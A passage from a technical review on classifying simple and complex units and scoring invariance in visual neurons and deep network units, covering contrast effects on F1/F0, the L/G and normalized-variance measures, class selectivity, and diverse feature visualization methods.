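With α = 1, G changes nothing. The filter and the weighted sum then merge into one larger linear filter, and the model is that of a simple cell. With α = 0, G is an ordinary ReLU and the model becomes Hubel and Wiesel's complex cell, a pool of identical simple cells at different positions. With α = −1, G returns the absolute value, so each filter responds equally to a pattern and to its negative, which brings the model close to the energy model. The function can also be written as

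G(x) = ((1 + α)/2) x + ((1 − α)/2) |x|

so α sets the mixture of a linear part, which keeps track of phase, and a part that ignores the sign of the filter's output.

Nguyen and colleagues also had responses to gratings for 29 of the neurons. In these, the fitted α correlated strongly with F1/F0 (r = 0.84), although the two numbers came from different stimuli. Across all 168 neurons, α ranged from about −1 to 1. Many neurons in area 17 had values near 1 and others had values below zero, but the dip test found no significant sign of two peaks in area 17 (p = 0.45, 104 neurons) or area 18 (p = 0.83, 64 neurons).

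Because α acts before the model's final rectification, the cell's firing threshold should distort it less than it distorts F1/F0. The result therefore agrees with the recordings of membrane potential and extends them to photographs. It is weaker as evidence that there is only one type. Noise blurs the estimates of α, which can merge two peaks into one, and the complex cells were the noisier group. Nguyen and colleagues found that a neuron's response to one showing of the photographs explained 35 per cent of the variance in its average response to the others for simple cells, but only 15 per cent for complex cells. Every fit also started from α = 0.5, midway between the pooling model of a complex cell (0) and the simple-cell model (1), and a fit to noisy data may stop before it has moved far from there.

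The model is not meant as a wiring diagram, since many different circuits could produce the same responses. Its α also does not measure phase sensitivity alone. If the Gaussian patch is wide compared with the stripes of a grating, the linear part largely cancels in the sum while the absolute values remain, so two neurons with the same α can have different F1/F0 ratios.

The same model could be fitted to a unit deep inside a large network. Unlike a neuron, the unit responds without noise and can be tested on any number of photographs, so neither noise nor a shortage of data need blur the estimates.

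### When the class changes with contrast

If units form a continuum, many will lie close to any boundary between the two classes, and a small change in the stimulus can alter how they are classified. Changes in contrast are the best-studied case.

Yunzab, Cloherty and Ibbotson (2019), in *Comparison of contrast-dependent phase sensitivity in primary visual cortex*, measured the F1/F0 ratio of cells in macaques, cats and mice at the contrast that gave each cell's highest firing rate and at the lowest contrast that still evoked a response. The ratio was significantly higher at low contrast in 46 of 105 complex cells in macaques (44 per cent), 114 of 365 in cats (31 per cent) and 13 of 63 in mice (21 per cent). Simple cells showed little or no consistent change. The animals received different anaesthetics, which may explain part of the difference between species.

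These counts are already corrected for a bias that affects cells with few spikes. Such a cell will have a high ratio by chance, because a few random spikes are rarely spread evenly over the cycle. Ten spikes at random phases give an average ratio of about 0.56, although the true value is 0. Yunzab and colleagues simulated a complex cell with the same low number of spikes, and counted an increase only if it exceeded 99 per cent of the simulated values. A network without random noise doesn't need this correction.

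A cell's ratio can rise without the cell changing class. Henry and Hawken (2013) also studied macaques and found that most complex cells stayed complex as contrast fell. Close to the lowest contrast that drove the cells, equal proportions of simple and complex cells changed class. Enlarging the grating beyond the best size barely changed the ratio, even in cells whose firing it strongly suppressed. The two studies' results are compatible because a complex cell whose ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.6 counts as changed in the first study but as stable in the second, where it is still complex.

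The firing threshold could explain the rise, since only the peaks of the input exceed it at low contrast. If so, the ratio for membrane potential should stay the same. *Synaptic Basis for Contrast-Dependent Shifts in Functional Identity in Mouse V1* reports that this ratio also rose in intracellular recordings from 20 mouse neurons, only a minority of them complex, so the cell's own threshold cannot be the whole cause. The paper proposes that the rise comes from the recurrent network described earlier, in which neighbouring cells contribute less when the input is weak and the direct, phase-sensitive input dominates. Thresholds in the cells that supply the input might have a similar effect.

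Whether contrast affects a unit's F1/F0 ratio in an artificial network can be worked out from the network's design. Suppose a network has ReLUs and pooling but no biases or normalization, and its images are coded so that uniform grey is zero. Multiplying the contrast of a grating by a positive number c then multiplies every pixel by c. Every layer's output is also multiplied by c, because convolution without a bias, max pooling and averaging all scale with their input, as does a ReLU, since max(0, cx) = c max(0, x). F1 and F0 are therefore both multiplied by c, and their ratio is the same at every contrast.

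A bias breaks this rule because it does not grow with contrast. If the input to the ReLU is b + c(m + a cos φ), the quantity that determines the ratio is no longer m/a but

m/a + b/(ca)

At high contrast the second term is small. As c falls, it takes over. The values below come from the formula for rectified responses.

| Unit | c = 1 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2, a = 1, no bias | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
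| m = 2, a = 1, bias −0.4 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.57 | silent |
| m = 0, a = 1, bias 0.2 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The unit with a negative bias behaves like the complex cells that become phase-sensitive at low contrast. The unit with a positive bias changes from simple to complex as contrast falls, because its modulation shrinks relative to its constant output. Reading the values before the ReLU does not remove this dependence on contrast in deeper layers, because biases in earlier layers have already changed the mixture of inputs.

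Several common design features act like a bias. Batch normalization in a trained network multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another. If image preprocessing does not code grey as zero, the first layer receives a constant input that does not shrink with contrast. Some networks instead divide each response by a constant plus the activity of neighbouring channels. The constant dominates at low contrast, so the division has little effect. As contrast rises, the neighbours' activity comes to dominate, and the ratio will change if that activity varies with phase.

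For these reasons, a class label should be reported with the contrast at which it was measured. Repeating the phase sweep at four or five contrasts, from the highest the image format allows down to the point where the response almost disappears, shows which units keep the same label throughout. For the others, the contrast at which the ratio crosses 1 is more informative than either label.

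## Scoring invariance to chosen transformations

A phase sweep tests a unit with stripes and a single transformation. Units deep in a network may respond to eyes or wheels instead, and researchers may want to know whether they tolerate rotation, changes of size or larger shifts. Researchers usually choose a transformation in advance, apply it in known amounts to images that activate the unit, and summarize the changes in its response as a score.

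### The ratio of two firing rates

*Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, 2009) proposed the first such score for a network's hidden units. The procedure has four steps.

1. Show the unit a large, varied set of images and set a threshold that 1 per cent of its responses exceed. The unit "fires" when its response is above the threshold.
2. Record the global firing rate G, the share of all images that make the unit fire. Here it is 0.01 by construction.
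3. Pick the images that drive the unit almost maximally and make transformed versions of each, for example all rotations of less than 15 degrees. The local firing rate L is the share of these versions that make the unit fire.
4. Calculate the score S = L/G.

A unit with L = 0.4 and G = 0.01 scores 40, because it fires 40 times as often to transformed versions of its best images as to images in general. A unit that fires half the time regardless of the image has L = 0.5 and G = 0.5, so it scores 1. A selective unit with no invariance also scores 1, because it fires no more often to rotated versions of its best images than to random images. The highest possible score is 1/G, which is 100 when G = 0.01.

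If G is 0.01 for every unit, S is 100 × L, and dividing by G does not change the ranking. The division matters only for units whose threshold cannot be set so that they fire on 1 per cent of images, which is a common problem with ReLUs. For example, a ReLU might respond to 0.5 per cent of images and output zero for the rest. With a threshold of zero or more, its G is at most 0.005, and with any lower threshold it is 1. When no threshold gave a G of 0.01, Goodfellow and colleagues let G rise above that value. Under that rule, this unit counts as firing on every image and scores 1, although it may be the most selective unit in its layer. It is better to leave the threshold at zero and report L and G separately.

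Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, object that nothing justifies the 1 per cent figure. The choice of percentage can change which of two units looks more invariant. In an invented example, two units' responses to random images follow the same exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so 1 per cent of responses exceed 4.6 and 5 per cent exceed 3.0. Each unit responds with 10 to its best image, which the researcher rotates from −45 to 45 degrees in steps of 5. Unit A's response falls by 1 for every 4 degrees of rotation. Unit B's response falls to 4 at the first step and stays there.

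| Unit | Threshold 4.6 (G = 0.01) | Threshold 3.0 (G = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| A | L = 0.47, S = 47 | L = 0.58, S = 12 |
| B | L = 0.05, S = 5 | L = 1.00, S = 20 |

Calculating L at several thresholds reveals such cases.

To score a whole network, Goodfellow and colleagues averaged S over the top 20 per cent of units in some experiments and over all units in others. They argued that a good network might use some units for an object's orientation, others for its position and others for its identity, and that averaging over all units would lower such a network's score. Quiroga and colleagues reply that the 2009 paper doesn't explain how to choose the percentage or give evidence that units divide up this way. The choice of percentage can change which of two layers scores higher. If 20 of a layer's 100 units score 60 and the rest score 2, the average is 60 for the top fifth but 13.6 for the whole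 layer, while a layer whose units all score 30 averages 30 in both cases. Taking the top units also favours scores that are high by luck, if each score is based on only a few images. For classifying units, the full distribution of scores is more useful than any average.

### Variance instead of a threshold

Quiroga and colleagues propose measures that need no threshold. They arrange a unit's responses in a table with a row for each image and a column for each transformation. The transformation variance (TV) is the variance within a row, averaged over the rows. The sample variance (SV) is the variance within a column, averaged over the columns. Their main measure, the normalized variance, is the ratio of the two:

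NV = TV/SV

An invented unit with three images and three rotations shows the calculation.

| Image | 0° | 90° | 180° | Variance of row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Variance of column | 19 | 12 | 28 | |

TV is 0.67, SV is 19.7 and NV is 0.03, so rotating an image changes the response far less than replacing it with another image. An NV of 0 means complete invariance, and an NV of 1 means the transformation changes the response as much as a new image does. Lower values therefore indicate greater invariance, the reverse of the L/G scale.

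To score a channel, Quiroga and colleagues average TV and SV over all positions and then divide the TV average by the SV average, because the ratios at single positions can vary greatly. Each position is compared only with itself, so a channel whose map shifts with the image does not score as invariant. The measure needs little data. With 24 images and 24 transformations, its values differed by at most 10.6 per cent from those obtained with 2,304 of each, and with 385 of each they differed by at most 1.5 per cent.

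They also tried an analysis of variance, which tests whether a unit's average response over all images differs between transformations. It rejected invariance for almost every unit, probably because tiny differences become significant in a large sample. The test can also fail to detect that a unit isn't invariant. If the images contain bars at all orientations, rotation changes a vertical-bar unit's response to every image but leaves its average the same. A further variant replaces the variance with the average distance between pairs of responses, which suits units that respond to several unrelated kinds of image.

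L/G and NV can give opposite results for the same unit. L/G depends on the images that the unit responds to most strongly and on whether the response crosses a threshold, whereas NV includes every image and every change in response. Suppose a unit responds with 10 to one of 100 images at all four rotations tested. It responds to each of the other 99 with 3 at two rotations and 0 at the other two, and the 3s are spread evenly over the four rotations. With a threshold of 5, L is 1 and the unit gets the top L/G score of 100. But TV and SV are both about 3, so NV is about 1, the value for a unit with no invariance. Which score is more useful depends on whether the weak responses affect the next layer.

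Quiroga and colleagues compared the two measures on a small convolutional network trained with increasing amounts of augmentation (random transformations of the training images). Invariance as measured by NV rose with augmentation, mainly in the fully connected layers near the output. Invariance as measured by L/G did not rise, and often fell. This is weak evidence against L/G, because they changed how it works. Their formula averages L over all images instead of only those that drive the unit best. A unit that responds only to vertical edges may fire to as many rotated photographs as upright ones, so it would score about 1, the same as a perfectly invariant unit. They also estimated the threshold from a normal distribution to save memory. This probably explains another of their objections, that L/G changes between a convolution and the ELU that follows it. The ELU, a smooth variant of the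 ReLU, preserves the order of responses, so with an exact threshold the unit would fire to the same images before and after it.

### Measures of class selectivity

A global firing rate of 1 per cent shows that few images drive a unit strongly, but it doesn't show what those images have in common. In networks trained to classify, researchers often check whether those images belong to one class. In *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several ways of checking this on about 5,200 units of AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They used the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly. One unit in the first fully connected layer responded best to monarch butterflies.

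| Measure | Definition | Value for the butterfly unit |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 most effective images that belong to the class | 0.98 |
| CCMAS | (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the mean response to the class and μ₂ the mean response to all other images | 0.92 |
| Hit rate | Share of the class's images that are among those 60 | 0.05 |
| Maximum informedness | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate, at the best threshold for the class | 0.82 |

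Zhou and colleagues (2015) used the term "object detector" for units with a precision above 0.75, so this unit would qualify easily. Yet its top 60 images included only 59 of the 1,241 monarch photographs, and 72 of the photographs produced no response. The hit rate of 0.05 could not have been much higher, because 60 images are only 4.8 per cent of 1,241. A fairer test measures the share of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than any image from another class. For the best unit in the sample, that share was only 8 per cent.

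Lowering the threshold catches more of the class but lets in many other images. For every unit, at least 96 per cent of the images that exceeded the best threshold came from other classes. Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors. But the 96 per cent partly reflects how rare each class is. Monarchs make up 0.17 per cent of the photographs, so even if a unit responded to 95 per cent of monarchs and only 5 per cent of everything else, about 97 per cent of the images it responded to would come from other classes. The result rules out units that can identify a class alone, but not units that provide useful evidence for one.

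CCMAS (class-conditional mean activation selectivity) was the least reliable measure. A unit that responds to only one image gets the maximum score of 1. One real unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was the orangutan. Gale and colleagues also examined three units in two later networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, that an automatic labelling method had identified as the best bus detectors. Buses made up 0, 27 and 53 per cent of the images that activated these units most strongly.

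The hit rate for a class measures how invariant a unit's response is to all the changes in view, lighting and background within that class. A unit that responds only to an open orange wing would have high precision for monarchs but a low hit rate. Its response might still be very invariant to rotation or size, but class labels are not enough to show this.

### Results by layer and transformation

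Goodfellow and colleagues tested two kinds of network, including a convolutional deep belief network, an early design that used pooling and learned without labels. They used both gratings and natural video. In the video test, the transformed versions of a frame were the five frames before and after it, at 60 frames per second. Video let them test rotation in depth, which is hard to apply to a photograph.

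| Test | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grating phase | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Grating orientation | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video, shifts | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video, rotation in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

Every invariance score rose from the first layer to the second, with the largest relative gain for out-of-plane rotation. Receptive fields grew from 11 to 31 pixels across, so a given shift was a smaller fraction of the field in the second layer. This alone may explain some of the gain in tolerance to shifts. In networks without convolution or pooling, invariance rose only modestly over three layers. The deeper layers lost a little tolerance to shifts and gained more tolerance to rotation.

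Tolerance to one transformation does not imply tolerance to another. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* reports 2026 experiments in which averaging each channel over all positions before the classifier made predictions more robust to shifts but not to rotation or changes in size. In *Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kanazawa, Sharma and Jacobs (2014) used L/G to test tolerance to changes in size on handwritten digits scaled to between 0.3 and 1.2 times their original size. A network that pooled over several sizes scored higher than an ordinary one.

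Photographs usually differ in several ways at once. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, therefore applied five or seven augmentations together and divided the variance of each unit's response among them. The augmentations included rotation, mirror reversal, blurring, erasing a rectangle and changing the colours. The class of the photograph was a further variable. The simplest of their measures is the first-order Sobol index:

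Sₐ = Var(E[r | a]) / Var(r)

Here r is the response and E[r | a] is its average at a given setting of augmentation a, taken over all the other variables. The first-order index leaves out interactions, so a low value is not enough to call a unit invariant. Suppose a unit responds to upright dogs and inverted cats but not to inverted dogs or upright cats. If all four are equally common, its average response is the same for both orientations and for both animals, so both first-order indices are 0 although orientation affects every response. The total Sobol index includes interactions and is 1 for each variable. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between the two variables, giving each a half.

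In AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, the augmentations generally accounted for less of the variance in deeper layers, and the class accounted for more. However, one channel in the third stage of ResNet18 remained sensitive to shifts and local blurring, and one at the end of VGG11's convolutional part remained sensitive to erased rectangles. Colour changes strongly affected both units and accuracy. Altering the hue reduced AlexNet's accuracy from 56 to 34 per cent, whereas rotation reduced it to 49 per cent.

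To check the indices, Kharyuk and colleagues altered each unit's output in proportion to its sensitivity to one augmentation. They compared the effect on accuracy for augmented photographs with the effect for unaltered ones. For blurring, greyscale, erasing and hue, the difference was generally largest when the photographs had undergone the same augmentation, which supports the first-order indices and Shapley values for those four. Mirror reversal showed no such match, and the total indices mostly failed the check.

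*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) includes newer designs but scores whole layers instead of averaging single-unit scores, because networks spread information over many units. It compares a layer's responses to an image before and after a small random rotation, shift and change of size. The equivariance score measures how well a linear recombination of positions can match the two sets of responses, and the invariance score measures how well they match without one. Both run from 0 to 1. In ResNet-101, equivariance fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 at the output, where invariance reached only 0.14. Invariance reached 0.28 in EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network, and mostly stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 in the vision transformer ViT-B/16. These scores cannot classify units, because a layer with a low score may still contain a minority of highly invariant units.

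*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares the features that four image encoders compute for a whole image before and after rotation. Similarity fell as the rotation angle increased in all four, most steeply in DINOv2 and less steeply in SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL. These similarity scores need a baseline, like the one G provides for a unit, because an encoder that gives similar features to any two images will also score high under rotation without any real invariance.

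### How the scores go wrong

Shifting, rotating or shrinking an image brings new content in at the edges. Quiroga and colleagues point out that many datasets show a centred object on a black background. Units near the edge of the map then receive only black from the original images, but not from shifted or enlarged ones, so SV is close to zero and NV can become very large. When Kharyuk and colleagues shifted photographs by moving the pixels that left one side to the opposite side, bars of high sensitivity appeared along the borders of their maps. It is safest to test a unit near the centre of the map and cut the shifted or rotated views from a larger photograph, so that no gaps need filling.

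Rotating an image by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees also blurs it slightly, because the new pixels are interpolated from the old ones. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, estimated this damage by comparing raw images with their rotated copies, without passing them through a network. On a scale where 0 means no change, the damage was about 0.0001, while the networks' equivariance errors peaked at between 0.04 and 0.51. But they found that their measure is barely affected by information lost through interpolation, so the effect on a single unit could be larger. A simple control is to rotate the image by 20 degrees and then back, so that any change in the unit's response must come from the interpolation.

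A high score may reflect the training images more than the network's design. When Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with random rotations, shifts and changes of size, invariance in the deepest layer was 0.41, compared with 0.28 without them. Schlesinger and colleagues found that augmentation made the final layer more consistent under rotation on most of their tasks, though not on adding colour to greyscale images. A researcher should therefore state which augmentations the training included, and test beyond their range. Kanazawa and colleagues trained on digits scaled to between 0.3 and 1 times their original size, so training had already covered most of the sizes in their test. An untrained copy of the network is also a useful comparison, because Quiroga and colleagues found that random weights already produce a stable pattern of invariance across layers.

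A network's predictions can be stable under a transformation even when its units are not invariant to it. Mirror reversal changed the accuracy of Kharyuk and colleagues' three networks by at most 0.1 percentage points, but individual channels were still clearly sensitive to the reversal.

Dead units, which output zero for every image, would count as invariant by TV alone. Quiroga and colleagues set the NV of dead units to 1 as a compromise, which groups them with units that respond but have no invariance. Excluding dead units and reporting their number is clearer. A unit that responds to only three of 10,000 test images has a score based on only those three. Searching a larger set, including the training images, shows whether such a unit has enough effective images for a test.

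## Searching for invariances that were not chosen in advance

Testing a unit with rotated or resized images measures only its tolerance to those changes. The unit may also respond to a grid of dark lines regardless of where the lines fall and what colour is between them, a combination that no standard list of transformations includes. Several groups have therefore searched instead for images that all drive the unit strongly but differ from one another as much as possible, and then examined what varies between them.

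### Why one preferred image is not enough

Researchers often visualize a unit by synthesizing its preferred image. They start from random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's response, adjust all the pixels slightly to increase the response, and repeat. For a simple unit, this produces a patch of stripes at the unit's preferred phase, and for a complex unit, it produces a similar patch at some phase. Neither image shows whether the unit would still respond if the stripes shifted.

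Repeating the search from fresh noise helps if the unit is perfectly invariant, like the energy model, because different starting points lead to different phases. But a pool of simple units with slightly unequal weights has a single best phase, and the search tends to end there even if every other phase gives a response above 80 per cent of the maximum. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, synthesized six images for such a pool, and four of them came out as the same best image.

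### Optimizing a batch of images together

Their solution is to optimize all the images at once and reward differences between them. For a batch of n images x₁ to xₙ, the search maximizes

L = Σ yᵢ + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here yᵢ is the unit's response to image i. The second term uses P(xᵢ), the probability that PixelCNN++, a separate model trained on small photographs, assigns to the image. This term discourages patterns that photographs rarely contain. The last term is the distance d between the two most similar images in the batch, and maximizing it makes them less alike. The weights α and λ set the importance of the second and third terms.

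Each image is exactly as large as the unit's receptive field, so the search covers one unit rather than its whole channel. Cadena and colleagues also fix the norm of every image, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Without that limit, even a linear filter would seem invariant, because the search could add any pattern the filter ignores and leave the response unchanged.

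Here d is the Euclidean distance between the responses of the preceding convolution layer to the two images. If that layer is already insensitive to phase, a phase shift adds almost nothing to d, so the search is unlikely to produce one. The method is therefore best at revealing invariance that arises in the last step before the unit.

The third term uses the minimum distance because a high average does not guarantee that the images cover the whole range of tolerance. Suppose a unit tolerates any size between 1 and 2, and the batch has six images. With three images at each end of the range, the average difference over all 15 pairs is 0.6. With six evenly spaced sizes it is only 0.47, so maximizing the average would favor leaving out the sizes in between. The minimum difference is 0 for the images at the ends and 0.2 for the evenly spaced ones. Cadena and colleagues make the argument with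 the energy model and two clusters of images half a cycle apart. They say that the clusters have a higher average distance than evenly spaced phases, but with six images both arrangements average 108 degrees of phase. The minimum distance still differs, at 0 degrees for the clusters and 60 degrees for the evenly spaced phases.

A larger λ gives more varied images and weaker responses. Cadena and colleagues try eleven values, each double the one before, and keep the largest at which the average response stays above 90 per cent of the maximum. They chose this threshold by looking at where the images began to deteriorate. The rule applies to the average, so a batch with five images at 100 per cent and one at 40 would pass. Each response is therefore worth checking separately.

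For the model complex cell, the threshold was 80 per cent, a level its response exceeds at every phase. With λ = 2, the six images spread evenly over the phase cycle. With λ = 10, some of them no longer drove the cell well. A model simple cell showed no comparable range in which the images could diverge with little loss of response.

### Texture and shape units in VGG-19

Cadena and colleagues applied the search to VGG-19, a network trained to classify photographs. They focused on conv3_1, its fifth convolution layer, because they had found earlier that layers around it best predict the responses of neurons in monkey V1. All of the layer's 256 channels were more invariant than channels in a copy of the network with random weights. Much of the invariance must therefore come from training and not from the architecture alone.

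Rewarding diversity increased the minimum distance between images at least twofold and up to a hundredfold, while reducing activation by at most 10 per cent. The hundredfold figure calls for caution. The axis of Cadena and colleagues' published histogram of these factors ends at 25. The factor is also relative to the minimum distance at λ = 0, so if two of the images there happen to be near duplicates, the starting distance is close to zero and even modest diversity produces a very large factor. It is safer to compare units by the distances themselves.

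The images suggested two kinds of invariance. One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background regardless of the position and orientation of the lines. Another unit responded to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field, and was sensitive to the shape's position but tolerated changes in its size and colour. Cadena and colleagues call units like the first texture detectors and units like the second shape detectors.

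Two indices quantify the difference.

To compute the **shift invariance index**, the researcher optimizes a new image, twice as large as the receptive field, so that crops from every position drive the unit as strongly as possible on average. The index is the average response to these crops divided by the average response to the diverse images found earlier.

To compute the **linear combination index**, the researcher averages each of the 15 possible pairs of the six diverse images pixel by pixel, restores the norm, and divides the unit's average response to the results by its average response to the original six. A texture unit scores low because averaging two shifted grids destroys the grid, while a shape unit scores high because a shape remains recognizable when its edges have moved only slightly.

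Calculations for two model cells help to interpret the indices. They assume that the large image is a grating of the preferred width.

| Model cell | Shift invariance index | Linear combination index |
|---|---|---|
| One rectified linear filter | about 0.3 | 1 or slightly more |
| Energy model, six evenly spaced phases | 1 | about 0.8 |

The energy model loses a fifth of the linear combination index because three of the 15 image pairs are half a cycle apart and cancel to grey when averaged. The linear filter has no invariance but still scores high on this index, because if two images drive it well, their rescaled average does too. A high linear combination index is therefore evidence of tolerance to deformation only if the diverse images really differ.

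Across many VGG-19 layers, and most clearly in the third block, units that scored high on one index scored low on the other. The definitions do not force this result, as the energy model shows. Shift invariance generally decreased with depth. Cadena and colleagues describe texture and shape units as the extremes of a spectrum. They did not test for a gap between them, so the two names are not evidence that the units form two separate classes.

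### Almost no phase-invariant units in ResNet-50

The early layers of ResNet-50 gave a different result, although the network had learned the same task and the receptive fields were similar in size. Cadena and colleagues found almost no units for which crops from the large image resembled the diverse images, and the shift invariance indices were lower than in VGG-19. Averages of image pairs still drove the units strongly, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of tolerance to local deformation. But the images were less diverse than those for VGG-19, and a linear filter would also respond strongly to such averages, so some of these units may have little invariance of any kind.

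The comparison cannot show which difference between the networks is responsible. ResNet-50 has skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, but it also has more layers, larger filters with a stride in its first layer, and batch normalization, which the original VGG-19 lacks. With only one trained copy of each network, the result could also depend partly on the random starting weights. Attributing it to skip connections would require training several copies of a single design with them and several without, then comparing the variation within each group to the difference between the groups.

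### Stretch-and-Squeeze

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) vary the choice of distance. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, starts from a reference image, usually the unit's preferred image, and has two objectives.

- Stretch: make the responses of a chosen earlier layer to the new image as different as possible from its responses to the reference. The chosen layer can also be the pixels themselves.
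- Squeeze: keep the target unit's response as close as possible to its response to the reference.

The search does not use gradients, so it never calculates how each pixel affects the response. A pretrained generator network turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image. In each round, the program produces 50 images from 50 such lists, records the responses and ranks the images. An image outranks another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. Among images that do not outrank each other, those with responses closest to the reference come first. The program uses the best 30 per cent to decide how to draw the next 50 lists, and continues for up to 500 rounds. The same procedure could in principle be used on a living neuron, since it requires only measured responses.

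The generator was trained on natural images, so it suppresses the fine noise that often appears in synthesized images. But it also limits the search, which cannot find an invariance if the generator cannot produce the images that would show it.

Tausani and colleagues studied 77 readout units of a ResNet-50, which are final units that each correspond to one object class, such as "cup". The network had undergone adversarial training, which makes it resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. Stretching in pixel space produced images that lowered the unit's activation by 34 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 11. Their average distance from the reference was 271, for colour images of 224 × 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1. This is a root-mean-square change of 0.70 per value, where a change from black to white is 1. Rotating, shifting or scaling the reference changed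 it less in pixel space than stretching did, and the most extreme of these changes lowered the activation more.

Stretching the pixels mostly changed the image's brightness and contrast, which is the easiest way to alter many pixel values at once. Stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer changed the object's pose or the number of copies of it. A classifier given a few dozen summary features of the pixels identified which layer had been stretched to produce an image with over 80 per cent accuracy for the adversarially trained network and near-perfect accuracy for a standard one, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

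Twenty-five people chose one of 12 object names for each image, this time with photographs as references. They recognized images from the adversarially trained network more often than images from the standard one. For the adversarially trained network, recognition was best when the pixels were stretched and declined with the depth of the stretched layer, whereas for the standard network it improved with depth. The images that these units respond to strongly can therefore differ greatly from those that people recognize. Testing only preferred images would not have revealed this difference, because people recognized those of the adversarially trained network about as well as photographs.

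### How much loss still counts as invariance

A unit is not obviously invariant to a change that reduces its activation by a third. A linear filter gives a useful baseline. If all images have the same norm and the filter's preferred image is among them, the filter's relative response to any other image is the cosine of the angle between that image and the preferred one. This determines how far apart two images can be while both keep a given share of the maximum response. The distances below are multiples of the norm.

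| Share of maximum response kept | Largest distance between two images |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.87 |
| 85 per cent | 1.05 |
| 80 per cent | 1.20 |
| 66 per cent | 1.50 |

Two unrelated images are typically about 1.41 apart. At a threshold of 66 per cent, even a filter with no invariance accepts images that are farther apart than this. A natural-image prior or a generator will exclude many of these images, so the real baseline is lower. Running the same search on a linear filter of similar size would show how much lower.

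Tausani and colleagues judged responses against those to photographs, because a synthesized preferred image can drive a unit harder than any photograph. They ended a search early once at least 90 per cent of the images matched the unit's strongest response to about 1.2 million photographs. In the pixel condition for the adversarially trained network, 489 of 770 runs reached the limit of 500 rounds without meeting this criterion. Those runs still produced very strong responses by this standard, averaging 85 per cent of the response to the best photograph, and most invariant images ranked among the top 0.1 per cent of photographs.

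Percentage changes in a readout unit's activation are also hard to interpret because the activation's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 30 to every readout unit's activation leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but turns a drop from 30 to 20 (33 per cent) into a drop from 60 to 50 (17 per cent). A 34 per cent loss in a readout unit therefore cannot be compared directly with a 10 per cent loss in a unit after a ReLU. For a readout unit, the activation's rank among those for photographs is more meaningful. The full curve of diversity against response, plotted beside a linear filter's, is more informative than the result at any one threshold for deciding whether an early unit is simple or complex.

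### Diverse images for recorded neurons

The batch search requires thousands of responses and a gradient, which a recording session cannot supply. Neuroscientists therefore train a network to predict a neuron's responses to photographs and run the search on that network. Cadena and colleagues did this for neurons in monkey V1 and found only phase-selective and phase-invariant cells. They concluded that V1 cells probably have no other major invariances, but later studies found some.

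Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, synthesized 20 images per neuron, starting from noisy copies of the preferred image. They required every image, not just the average, to reach 85 per cent of the response to the preferred image, and measured distance in pixels. Their diversity index puts the average distance D between a neuron's images on a scale set by ideal model cells:

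index = (D − D_simple) / (D_complex − D_simple)

The index is 0 for an ideal simple cell and 1 for an ideal complex cell, which gives it a baseline that a raw distance lacks. Index values for 10,228 mouse neurons varied continuously.

For some neurons, the images were nearly identical, as expected of simple cells, and for a few they showed stripes at varying phases. Others responded to any crop from a particular texture. Many were what Ding and colleagues call bipartite. One part of the receptive field required a fixed pattern, while the other responded to different crops of a texture, usually one with finer detail. An intermediate diversity index may therefore come from a neuron that is moderately tolerant throughout its receptive field or from one that is tolerant in only one part of it.

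To test the predictions, the diverse images were shown to the same mice the next day or later. In 500 neurons, chosen mostly for high diversity, these images evoked 75 per cent of the response to the preferred image, compared with a predicted 85 per cent. Images built entirely from texture crops evoked only 31 per cent of the response to the diverse images, whereas images that combined a fixed part with texture crops evoked 86 per cent. This supports the division of the receptive field into two parts.

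A control that Ding and colleagues ran on neurons would also be useful for network units. They made images that were closer in pixels to a neuron's preferred image than any of its 20 diverse images were. If the neurons were linear filters, these closer images would have driven them more strongly than the diverse ones, because at a fixed norm a linear filter's response depends only on the distance from its preferred image. Instead, the closer images evoked 55 per cent of the response to the diverse images if they were synthetic and 63 per cent if they were taken from photographs. The neurons therefore tolerate particular kinds of change, and their diverse images are not just a product of a lenient threshold.

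Defining invariance by the size of the response may not suit later visual areas. Ding and colleagues note that neurons in the inferotemporal cortex often respond less when an object moves or changes size but keep the same order of preference among objects. An 85 per cent rule would miss that kind of invariance.

### From separate images to a continuous range

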